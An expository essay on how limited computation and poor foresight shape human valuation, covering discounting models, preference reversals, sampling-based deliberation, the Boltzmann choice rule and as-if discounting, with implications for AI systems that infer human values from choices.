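# Limited computation and poor foresight in human valuation, and what they mean for inferring human values

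## What it means to value an option, and what counts as inconsistency

Human valuation is the process by which people judge how much an option is worth to them, from a meal to a pension plan. Economic theory has long described a person who knows what will follow from each option and can work out which is best. Real choices often don't fit this description. People take the smaller of two sums when it is available soon but the larger when both are a year off, and they put very different prices on the same delay depending on how it is described. Such people may have odd or unstable values, or their values may be steady enough but they may have too little time to think, and know too little about what is coming, to act on them accurately. The American social scientist Herbert Simon called choice under those limits bounded rationality. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who tries to learn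 what people want from what they choose, now including developers of AI systems that learn from human choices.

### The full procedure

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, an article of 1955, set down the parts that a model of rational choice normally contains. The person has a set of alternatives, and knows which outcomes could follow from each one and how probable they are. The person also attaches to every outcome a number for how much they value it, which economists call its utility. To choose, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products for each alternative, and take the alternative with the highest total. That total is the alternative's expected utility:

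EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over every outcome s that could follow from alternative a.

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 60 to keeping her job. A new firm offers her another, which she would value at 80 if the firm prospers and at 20 if it folds. If she thinks the firm has a 70 per cent chance of prospering, the offer is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 and she should move. At 65 per cent, it is worth 59 and she should stay. An error of five percentage points in her forecast can therefore change her decision even though what she cares about stays the same.

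The usual way to measure utility is to infer it from a person's preferences between lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If this person is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the scale can't be used to compare one person's 3/4 with another's.

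Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists exactly when a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. The person can rank any two options (completeness). If they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A (transitivity). If they rank an option between a worse one and a better one, they are indifferent between it and some lottery over the other two (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change how they rank the two (independence). If a person's choices break these conditions, no assignment of utilities can reproduce those choices as the maximisation of expected utility.

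The theorem concerns preferences, but an observer sees only choices. Many economists connect the two through revealed preference, the view that a preference is simply a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which helps to explain the choice. If preference is nothing but choice, nobody can choose against their preference, so no choice can count as a mistake.

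### What consistency requires

The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and yet A to C will swap A for B, then B for C, and then give up C plus a small payment to get A back. They now have A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

The philosopher Larry Temkin disputes transitivity, arguing that different features may stand out in different comparisons. When someone compares three cars, for example, speed may stand out between the first and second, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. John Broome replies that if the alternatives change what an option is for the person, its description should include that change, and if they don't, transitivity holds. This reply preserves transitivity, but with fine enough descriptions any pattern of choice comes out consistent, so somebody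 has to decide which differences in description count as differences in outcome.

Some changes in how a choice is presented plainly should not affect how much a person values an option. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes an experiment that Loewenstein ran in 1988, in which two groups put a price on the same one-year delay in receiving a video recorder. People who did not expect the recorder for another year would pay $54 on average to get it immediately, while people who expected it immediately demanded $126 to wait the year.

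Preferences must also be time-consistent, meaning that the plan someone prefers today for next year is the plan they will still prefer when next year comes, provided they have learned nothing new. The psychiatrist George Ainslie identifies this stability of motives as an assumption of expected utility theory. A preference reversal violates one of these requirements, because the person chooses A over B in one framing or at one time, and B over A in another, though the outcomes are unchanged.

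### Discounting, and a reversal in money

Economists compare outcomes at different dates by multiplying the utility of each by a discount function D(t), the value today of one unit of utility t periods away. Most of the literature uses one of three forms of D(t).

- Exponential: D(t) = δ^t, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ is a constant discount rate per period. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937, while calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way.
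- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where a larger α means steeper discounting. The rate is high for short delays and falls for long ones.
- Quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every later period, with β between 0 and 1. Everything that is not immediate takes one extra cut, β, and ordinary exponential discounting does the rest.

Suppose someone is offered a choice between $100 today and $120 in a month, and then a choice between $100 in twelve months and $120 in thirteen. The table gives each payment's value today, counting each dollar as one unit of utility.

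| Discount function (monthly) | $100 now | $120 in 1 month | $100 in 12 months | $120 in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 100 | 96 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Hyperbolic, α = 0.25 | 100 | 96 | 25 | 28.2 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 100 | 95 | 70.9 | 84.2 |

The exponential discounter takes the smaller sum both times. Each month of delay multiplies value by 0.8 wherever the month falls, so delaying both payments by a year cannot change which one is preferred. For the hyperbolic discounter, the first month of delay multiplies value by 0.8 and the thirteenth by about 0.94, so this discounter chooses the larger sum when both payments are a year further away. The beta-delta discounter applies β to both distant payments, so β cancels out when they are compared.

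Two answers given on the same day don't contradict each other, since they concern four payments on four dates. The contradiction comes a year later, when the person who picked the $120 can now have the $100 and wants to switch. Frederick and colleagues point out that the classic studies asked for both answers at one sitting (someone might want $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30) and only inferred the later switch. That inference is sound only if the discount function stays the same over time.

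There is plenty of older evidence that measured discount rates fall with delay. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in the future to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. But when Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, the decline across studies disappeared. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discounted more in total over two years when asked about three eight-month periods separately than when asked about the two years as a whole. They also discounted the later periods at least as steeply as the first. This looks more like an effect of how the question divides time than a preference for the present.

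Money is also an awkward way to measure discounting, because the formulas discount utility, not money. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, recall Ramsey's 1928 warning that anyone who can borrow and lend at a given rate should trade present for future money at that rate, however impatient they are. If someone can borrow $100 for a month at 5 per cent interest, choosing $100 today over $120 next month leaves them $15 worse off. People who make that choice may doubt that the $120 will arrive, be unable to borrow, or not have thought of borrowing.

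Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, looked for choices that hyperbolic discounting cannot produce either. He asked one group of students to choose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55 per cent chose to wait. A second group chose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and 54 per cent refused to wait. Under hyperbolic discounting, discount rates never rise with distance, so anyone who wants more than 39 cents for one day's delay in 2005 should want at least as much for each of the 365 days before it. That adds up to more than $142.35, and the first group was offered only $140.07 for waiting, so refusals should have been at least as common there. The gap was modest (Rubinstein put the probability of its arising by chance at about 3 per cent), but a second experiment, with dated payments of $997 and $1,000, also went against the hyperbolic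 prediction. His explanation is that people first check whether the sums or the dates look alike, and decide on whichever does not. For example, $467.00 and $467.39 look alike, so people choose by date. On this account, the discount function summarises some of the choices but does not describe how people made them.

### Why nobody carries out the full procedure

Simon's 1955 objection to expected utility theory was more basic than any particular anomaly. To maximise expected utility, a person must foresee every possible outcome, put a definite value on each, rank them all consistently, and know their probabilities. Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He attributed this to limits of "computational and predictive ability". The phrase already appeared in his 1953 draft, also titled *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, and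 it covers two separate problems, limited computation and poor foresight.

Chess is a clear example of too little computation. The rules and the board give a player all the information needed, and every position is objectively won, lost or drawn. But Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight a side, allow about 10^24 variations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. Because each position has a right answer, a player who thinks for longer gets closer to it.

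Selling a house shows how missing information can prevent someone from finding the best choice. Offers come in day by day, and the seller must accept or refuse each one. Simon showed that the best rule is to accept an offer if it exceeds what you would expect to get by refusing it and following the same rule afterwards. If there is a last day on which the house will certainly sell, the seller can work backwards from it. The calculation is manageable, but it requires the probabilities of all future offers, which the seller does not have and cannot get by thinking harder. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high price in mind, adjust it as offers come in, and accept the first offer that is good enough, a strategy he later named satisficing.

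People can also be ignorant of their own future tastes. In Simon's example, a person does not know how well they like cheese until they have eaten some. Limited computation and poor foresight both affect most real decisions, since a forecast takes effort as well as information, but the remedies differ. Time and a pencil help with the chess problem, but finding out how well one likes cheese requires tasting it.

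### Three readings of an inconsistent choice

Someone who takes $100 today and also picks the $120 for next year may simply have an unusual preference. Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from exponential discounting mostly do not regard their choices as errors, and need not be violating any principle they think they should uphold. The Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, is a similar case involving risk. In a draw with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 on every ticket to $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Both options pay $2,400 on the same 66 tickets. When those prizes are removed, many people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, which violates independence. But a person can say that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than getting nothing from a long shot, and Broome's rule then counts these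 as two different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this sort of risk aversion as one of four challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. The other three are unbounded value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities.

The same choice may be a mistake. In 1889 the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued that people form "a more or less incomplete picture" of their future wants, because they either can't imagine them fully or won't make the effort. On that view, the person who takes the $100 has misjudged what next month's $120 will be worth to them, and would choose differently if they saw it clearly. The field's usual term for such behaviour is "present-biased", but Ericson and Laibson prefer "present-focused" because "bias" presupposes that the behaviour is wrong.

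The choice may also be what researchers call resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited computation once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose this as a common explanation for many known biases. Their claim is stronger than Simon's. He thought that people generally do not know how much time and effort further search would take, and that their shortcuts might not be the best even for their own level of ability. Theorists also need to constrain their assumptions about how much effort thinking takes, because if they could assume any amount, they could make almost any mistake look optimal.

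Ericson and Laibson distinguish the rival models partly by whether a person would pay to remove one of their own future options. Someone who expects to give in to temptation might, but someone who takes the money now because the payer may default would not, since for them more options are never worse. Someone who misperceives lengths of time would try to correct the misperception, as with an optical illusion. In practice, people rarely buy pure commitments and pay little for them, which is some evidence against the idea that people know they will be tempted. It is not evidence against temptation itself, because people who don't foresee their own weakness won't pay to guard against it.

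### Why the reading matters

An adviser who has watched a client take the $100 and must now arrange the client's savings needs to know why the client took it, because three explanations fit the same behavior. If the client has an unusual preference, the adviser should respect both answers and keep some money within reach. If the client made a mistake, the answer about next year is the better guide, and the adviser should lock the money away. If the client doubted that the $120 would ever come, locking money away would not help, but a guarantee of payment would change the choice.

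Economists face the adviser's problem whenever they use the beta-delta formula to judge a policy, because they have to decide whether β is part of the person's values. According to Rubinstein, economists often assumed, "though with some hesitation", that it is not, and measured welfare with δ alone. The choices used to estimate β cannot show whether this assumption is right.

When machine learning researchers infer a person's goals from behaviour, or train a model on human judgements, they mostly assume that people maximise a utility function apart from some random error, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Random error scatters choices around the best option, so it averages out with enough data. A consistent tendency to choose the sooner payment does not average out, and a system built on this assumption will record it as something the person values.

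## When thinking is costly: how long to deliberate and how few samples to use

Thinking about a choice takes time and effort that a person could use for something else, so at some point it is better to stop and choose. Someone who stops early will sometimes pick the option they like less, and may answer differently when asked the same question again. Thinking with few or noisy samples also biases choices in consistent directions, so the errors do not average out.

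### The value of one more thought

In 1968 James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently suggested choosing steps of thought by how much each should improve the decision, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, recount. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Thinking does not alter the options. It can only alter which of them looks best, so a thought that could not change the decision is worthless. The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the decision from one more step, minus the cost of that step:

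VOC = E[value of the best-looking option after the step] − value of the best-looking option now − cost of the step

To use this as a stopping rule, a person lists the possible results of the next thought, works out which option would look best after each, and averages the estimated values of those options. If the average exceeds the value of the current favourite by more than the value of the time and effort the thought would take, they think again; otherwise, they choose the favourite.

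Suppose a man is choosing between two flats and has no idea which would suit him better. He compares them by imagining a day in each. Each comparison, or sample, favours the better flat with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Picking the better flat is worth 1 to him and picking the worse one is worth 0. A guess is therefore worth 0.5 and a choice after one sample is worth 0.7, so the first sample has a VOC of 0.2 minus its cost.

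The second sample agrees with the first with probability 0.58, which raises his confidence to 84.5 per cent, and disagrees with probability 0.42, which returns it to 50 per cent. His average confidence is then 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as before, so under the one-step rule he stops after one sample, however little time or effort the next would take. Stopping there can be a mistake, because two more samples could change his mind, while one could at most produce a tie. Hay and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of looking one step ahead. They also proved that whenever the one-step rule favours more thought, the best possible policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early.

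A better method compares whole plans. In the table, the man decides in advance how many samples to take and goes with the majority.

| Samples | Picks the better flat | Net value, sample costs 0.05 | Net value, sample costs 0.02 | Contradicts himself if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | **0.650** | 0.680 | 42% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 0.724 | 34% |
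| 5 | 83.7% | 0.587 | **0.737** | 27% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.524 | 0.734 | 22% |

At a cost of 0.05 he should take one sample, and at 0.02 he should take five. The last column assumes he thinks afresh each time. With one sample, the probability that he gives different answers on two occasions is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, even though what he wants from a flat never changes. An observer who treated each answer as his true preference would conclude that his tastes were unstable.

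He can do better still by using the results so far to decide when to stop. If he samples until one flat is two ahead, he picks the better flat 84.5 per cent of the time and needs about 3.4 samples on average. Even at a cost of 0.05 per sample, this rule gives a net value of 0.672, slightly more than the best fixed plan. There is no upper limit on how many samples he might take, because each tie returns him to his starting position, and if sampling was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now. But Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's expected number of steps cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step, which here is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

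### How a rejected option can reverse a choice

When thinking takes time or effort, a choice between two options can also depend on a third. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and C has a known value. Learning the true value of either A or B subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. It is best to investigate A first if C is worth 0, and B first if C is worth 1.

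Now suppose that A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1.75. When C is worth 0, the person checks A, finds 1.5, and takes it, because checking B as well would gain them 0.125 on average, less than the 0.2 it costs. When C is worth 1, they check B, find 1.75, and take it. The value of C changed their choice between A and B, even though they turned C down both times. Someone who knew only the three values and the two choices would see an inconsistency, but each time the person checked the options in the best available order.

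### Deciding how long to think

An old objection is that working out how long to think also takes thought. In the simplest case that Hay and colleagues solve, a choice between a known option and an unknown one, the work needed to find the best stopping policy grows with the inverse square of the cost of each thought, so halving that cost quadruples the work. If people must also decide how much effort to put into finding the policy, the problem seems to have no end.

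Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask what share of the available time should go to planning how to solve a problem, since time spent planning can't be spent solving it. A crude rule that takes almost no time, such as looking one step ahead, may therefore work better than an exact calculation.

Another reply is that the chooser need not do the calculation. Computer scientists call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would perform better. This standard applies to the program, whatever process produced it. Similarly, a person could follow a good stopping rule learned through practice, as cyclists balance without solving equations. The reply works well for choices that people make often and get feedback on, such as which queue to join. It is weaker for choosing a pension or a spouse, because few people have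 had practice.

### Do people really use so few samples?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, asked how many samples a person should take when each one delays the next decision. They assumed that people imagine possible states of the world in proportion to how likely they think each one is, then choose the option that would be best in most of the states they imagined. Here, unlike in the flats example, the man is sampling his own uncertain beliefs, so more samples cannot make those beliefs better informed. If he is 70 per cent sure that the tunnel is faster than the bridge, he will be right 58 per cent of the time with one sample, 63 per cent with five, and 70 per cent with unlimited samples.

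Averaged over all degrees of confidence from 50 to 100 per cent, the formula from Vul and colleagues gives 50 per cent accuracy for a guess, 66.7 for one sample, 70 for three and 75 for unlimited thought. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, they found that one sample maximises the reward per minute as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. They consider ratios near ten realistic for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation.

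Evidence that people do sample comes from comparing individuals with groups. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict, for example, the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times, but individual answers were spread out much like the real times, as if each person had imagined one or a few cakes. In 2008, Goodman and colleagues found something similar when they re-examined how more than 100 people had sorted objects into two categories. The group's average matched an ideal learner who weighs every possible rule, while each individual's answers across seven test objects looked as if that person had used one or two rules.

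The same spread would appear if people had seen different cakes and each answered from firm beliefs based on that limited experience. Vul and colleagues concede that their data on prices do not settle this, since one person's repeated guesses about the price of a diamond ring varied much less than guesses from different people. They favour sampling because two guesses by the same person become less alike as time passes between them, and are less alike in people with poorer working memory. Both findings are consistent with people remembering and reusing earlier samples. Most of this evidence concerns judgements of fact, however, and someone who estimates baking times from a few imagined cakes may use another method to work out how much they would enjoy a holiday.

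If people adjust how much they think to the value of thinking, they should also take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. When one outcome occurs 70 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts it is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people predict it on only about 70 per cent of trials, as they would if they based each prediction on one sample, and are right 58 per cent of the time. Across the experiments, the effective number of samples rose with the money people could gain by always predicting the more common outcome, with a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.81). This supports the theory, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and almost any theory in which people try harder for more money would predict a positive correlation.

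### Resource-rational analysis as a method

The study of samples is an instance of a more general procedure. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining how people think by working out what would make the best use of their limited resources. The researcher goes through these steps:

1. State the problem the person is solving, such as picking the option with the highest expected utility.
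2. Specify which mental operations are available and what each one costs.
3. Find the procedure, among those the person could carry out, with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they disagree, revise the assumptions about the problem, the operations or the costs, and repeat.

Classical rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson introduced in 1990, also derives behaviour from a person's goals and environment, but assumes as few mental limits as possible. Research on heuristics and biases, in the tradition of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, instead identifies the shortcuts people use and the errors that follow from them. Lieder and Griffiths object that researchers have proposed so many shortcuts that nobody can say which one a person will use in a new situation. Ho and Griffiths (2021) raise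 the same objection in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, because engineers need predictions for settings that no psychologist has studied.

But lists of shortcuts can predict very well for kinds of decision that have already been studied. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition in which entrants saw how often people chose each gamble in 90 pairs and had to predict choices for other pairs. The winner combined several heuristics from the psychological literature, and off-the-shelf machine learning generally did worse than the psychologists' models. Later, with data on over 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no built-in theory beat all the existing psychological models, but a mixture of the classic theories matched it with far less data. None of these comparisons tests the main claim for resource rationality, that it should carry over to kinds of decision on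 which nobody has trained a model.

The most serious objection is that researchers may choose the costs in step 2 after seeing the behaviour. Someone who always takes one sample before choosing a flat could be following the best fixed plan at any cost between 0.042 and 0.20 per sample, so this behaviour hardly constrains the theory. The theory becomes testable once the researcher holds the cost fixed and changes something else. If each sample costs 0.05 and the better flat becomes worth 2 instead of 1, the best fixed number of samples rises from one to five. If each sample costs 0.15, the same change leaves the best number at one. An independent measure of the cost, such as response time, would further narrow the range of possible costs.

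This reply defends particular models but not the whole programme. A model passes a real test when it fits one experiment with a cost estimated from another. But if it fails, step 5 lets the researcher keep the assumption of optimality and look for another cost, so no single result counts against that assumption. Griffiths does not claim that limited computation explains every case of suboptimal behaviour. He said so after his 2019 talk *Humans: Doing More With Less*, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar and fat while knowing that it harms them, which has nothing to do with limited calculation.

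### Where the Boltzmann choice rule comes from

Many models of noisy choice specify how often a person picks each option but leave out the steps of thought. The most common one in machine learning is the Boltzmann choice rule, in which the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where U(a) is the option's utility and β is a precision parameter. In *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs*, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) derive this rule from a trade-off between getting a good outcome and limiting the information processing needed to choose it, rather than treating it as a convenient formula for random error.

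Suppose that, without thinking, a person would choose each option with some default probability p₀(a). By thinking, they can shift to new probabilities p(a), but they pay for how far they move. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) × ln[p(a)/p₀(a)]. If each unit of information costs 1/β, the person should choose the probabilities that maximise

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × ln[p(a)/p₀(a)].

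At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot help, so the gain from each option less its marginal cost must be the same for all of them:

U(a) − (1/β) × ln[p(a)/p₀(a)] = constant.

Solving for p(a), and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Σ p₀(b) × exp(β × U(b)), where the sum runs over every option b.

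If all options start out equally likely, p₀ cancels, leaving the Boltzmann rule. When β is very large, processing information takes almost no effort and the person nearly always picks the best option. When β is close to zero, they choose according to their default probabilities, p₀. In this derivation, β measures how easy it is to think, while U represents how strongly the person wants each option. β and U are hard to tell apart in practice, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

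For the two flats, whose utilities differ by 1, choosing the better one 70 per cent of the time corresponds to β = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. At this β, the thinking needed to move from a coin toss to 70 per cent uses up 0.10 of utility, leaving a net value of 0.60. Reaching 83.7 per cent would use up 0.29 in total and leave 0.54, so this person should stop at 70 per cent. The sampling account gives β a more concrete meaning. Someone who samples until one flat is T ahead picks the better one with odds of (0.7/0.3)^T, which is a Boltzmann rule with β = 0.85 × T, so waiting for a lead of two instead of one doubles β.

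The derivation justifies the rule only if the effort of thinking is proportional to an information measure, which may not be true of someone comparing two flats. When the default is even, the rule also implies that better options are always more likely to be chosen and that the odds between two options never depend on a third. The example with options A, B and C violates the second condition, even though the chooser thinks in the best possible order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that random noise around the best option cannot reproduce framing effects or people's misjudgement of very high and very low probabilities.

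### Why extreme outcomes come to mind

A person who takes few samples will often miss rare outcomes. Someone who tries a gamble five times has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, and people who learn about gambles this way tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. Missing a rare disaster could be fatal. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, give the example of Russian roulette, with a five in six chance of a small thrill, valued at 1, and a one in six chance of death, valued at minus one billion. A person who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would need 51 samples to turn the game down 99.99 per cent of the time. For a one-in-a-million disaster, they would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50 per cent chance of considering it.

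The remedy is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from the average. If a gamble has two outcomes, this means imagining both equally often, whatever their odds. A person who thought about Russian roulette this way would need 14 samples instead of 51. To correct for imagining death too often, they would give each imagined death less weight. With few samples, this correction is incomplete and extreme outcomes still get too much weight. Lieder and colleagues argue that the bias is worth accepting because the estimates vary much less from one occasion to the next and the decisions are better overall.

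This is circular because the person would need to know the average utility to decide which outcomes to imagine when estimating it. Lieder and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing that the imagined outcomes come from memory, where each experience leaves a trace whose strength depends on how far its utility was from a reference point set by past experience. A gambler who has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once may then recall the win about as readily as all the losses combined.

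Lieder and colleagues cite experiments in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones, and gave them more weight when deciding. People whose memories were more biased overweighted those outcomes more. They also predicted, and then found, that the more extreme people consider an event, the more they overestimate its frequency. These results support a link between extremity, memory and choice. They are weaker evidence that the bias exists because it saves computation, since the same pattern would appear if people remembered emotional events better for any other reason. In either case, a tourist who avoids snorkelling because sharks come to mind easily may like it as much as the tourists who go.

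### When value depends on what you compare with

In the examples so far, people had a utility for each outcome and sampled only which outcome would occur. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in *Decision by Sampling* (2006) that people have no stable scale for money, and instead judge a sum by comparing it with a few others that they remember or see in front of them. Someone offered a $30 bonus might recall sums of $5, $10, $12, $40 and $200. The bonus is larger than three of these five, so it feels fairly good. If they had just paid several large bills, they might recall $20, $50, $80, $150 and $300 instead, and the same bonus would feel less good because it is larger than only one of them.

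This would explain why an extra $10 usually matters less on top of a large sum than a small one. People come across small sums more often, so going from $10 to $20 passes many remembered amounts, while going from $1,010 to $1,020 passes hardly any. It would also mean that experimenters could change people's apparent utility for money by changing which sums they see. Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris reported this effect in 2015. But in a series of replications published in 2019, Alempaki and colleagues, including Stewart, found the same shift in fitted utility curves even in designs where decision by sampling predicts none. They found no such pattern when they compared choices directly, without fitting a model. Their simulations suggested that fitting slightly wrong models of choice could produce the shift. The theory may still be right that comparisons matter, but model fitting could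 account for the most striking evidence for it.

### Imprecise numbers and caution over small sums

Many people turn down small gambles that favour them on average. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining this as a dislike of risk. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, under this theory, someone who refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021), Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford attribute the caution to an imprecise sense of how large the sums are.

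Their participants chose repeatedly between a certain amount and a 58 per cent chance of a larger one. In the model, a person who reads "$20" does not register exactly 20. They form a noisy impression of its size, with an error proportional to the amount, and combine it with what they expect sums in this setting to be. This pulls the estimate towards a typical amount, as a sensible correction for noise should. (Forecasts of future rewards undergo a similar pull.) If b is the share of a difference in log amounts that survives the correction, a person is indifferent when

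larger amount / certain amount = (1/0.58)^(1/b).

With perfect perception, b is 1 and the ratio is 1.72, so a 58 per cent chance of $17.24 is as good as a certain $10. If b is 0.8, the ratio rises to 1.98 and the prize must be $19.76 for the person to value the two options equally. The two sums look closer together than they are, so the larger one seems too small to justify the risk. Noise alone would make choices vary in both directions, but correcting for it makes them cautious on average.

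In the experiment, people often answered the same question differently on different trials. How often they took the gamble depended on the ratio of the two amounts, much as in the model, and hardly at all on whether both were large or small. But a person who perceived the amounts perfectly and valued winnings of x dollars at x^0.8 would be indifferent at exactly the same ratio. An adviser should respect that person's real distaste for risk, whereas someone with noisy perception would take more of these gambles if they saw the amounts more clearly. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change how precisely people perceive the amounts, for example by giving them less time or more practice. Only caution that comes from imprecise perception should change as a result.

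## Noisy forecasts of future rewards

A person who perceives sums of money imprecisely, and sensibly corrects for it, can look as if they dislike risk. Future rewards are even harder to perceive, because people have to imagine them. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller than they are. He added that past pleasures look smaller too, which impatience cannot explain because people aren't waiting for them.

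### How a patient person comes to discount

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, turned this idea into a model. It describes a person who cares about next year's pleasures exactly as much as today's, but does not know how large they will be. Suppose she is considering a holiday t months away, whose true utility is u. She imagines the holiday and arrives at a simulated value

s = u + ε,

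where the error ε is zero on average. Distant events are harder to imagine, so the variance of ε grows with the delay. In the main version of the model the variance is σ_ε² × t, as it would be if every month between now and the holiday added its own independent error.

She also knows what holidays are usually like. Their utilities have a mean of µ and a variance of σ_u², and these make up her prior. A very high simulated value could mean a wonderful holiday or just a flattering error, so she should move only part of the way from µ towards s. When both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the best fraction is the covariance of u and s divided by the variance of s:

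D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε² × t) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = σ_ε² / σ_u².

Her estimate is therefore µ + D(t) × (s − µ). Over many people the errors cancel out, and the average estimate of a holiday with true value u is

µ + D(t) × (u − µ).

If µ is zero, this is D(t) × u, the formula for hyperbolic discounting. The parameter α normally measures impatience, but here it is the ratio of the noise in one month of forecasting to the variation among holidays. Gabaix and Laibson call the result as-if discounting, because it looks like impatience but comes from uncertainty about the value of future rewards.

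The holidays she estimates at 4 have an average true value of 4, so her estimates are not biased in the ordinary sense. The estimates look too low only to an observer who knows the true values and watches her choose among better-than-average rewards, which are the kind experiments usually offer.

### Shrinking rewards and milder harms

Let α be 0.1 and µ be zero. A person can have a reward worth 6 now or one worth 8 in ten periods. She knows the value of the immediate reward, but D(10) is 0.5, so on average she estimates the later one at 4 and takes the 6. If both rewards are thirty periods further off, she estimates them at 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 and 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and prefers the larger. Thirty periods later, she knows the value of the first reward but still has only a noisy estimate of the second, so she switches. Her preference has reversed because she has learned more about one reward than the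 other, not because her values have changed.

These are averages, and individual choices also depend on each person's errors. Gabaix and Laibson's formula for choice probabilities implies that some people would still wait for the later reward when the early one was at hand, although they write that everyone would take the early one. If σ_u is 5, about 79 per cent of people take the immediate 6 over the later 8. When both rewards are thirty periods further off, only 51 per cent prefer the 8, and that figure never rises much above 52 per cent, however distant the pair. The majority for the 8 would be bigger if a person's errors about the two rewards tended to go in the same direction, since they would partly cancel in the comparison. Gabaix and Laibson assume that the errors are independent, to keep the mathematics simple.

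The prior mean need not be zero. The table shows average estimates when it is 1 and α is still 0.1.

| True value | Estimate when immediate | 10 periods away | 30 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

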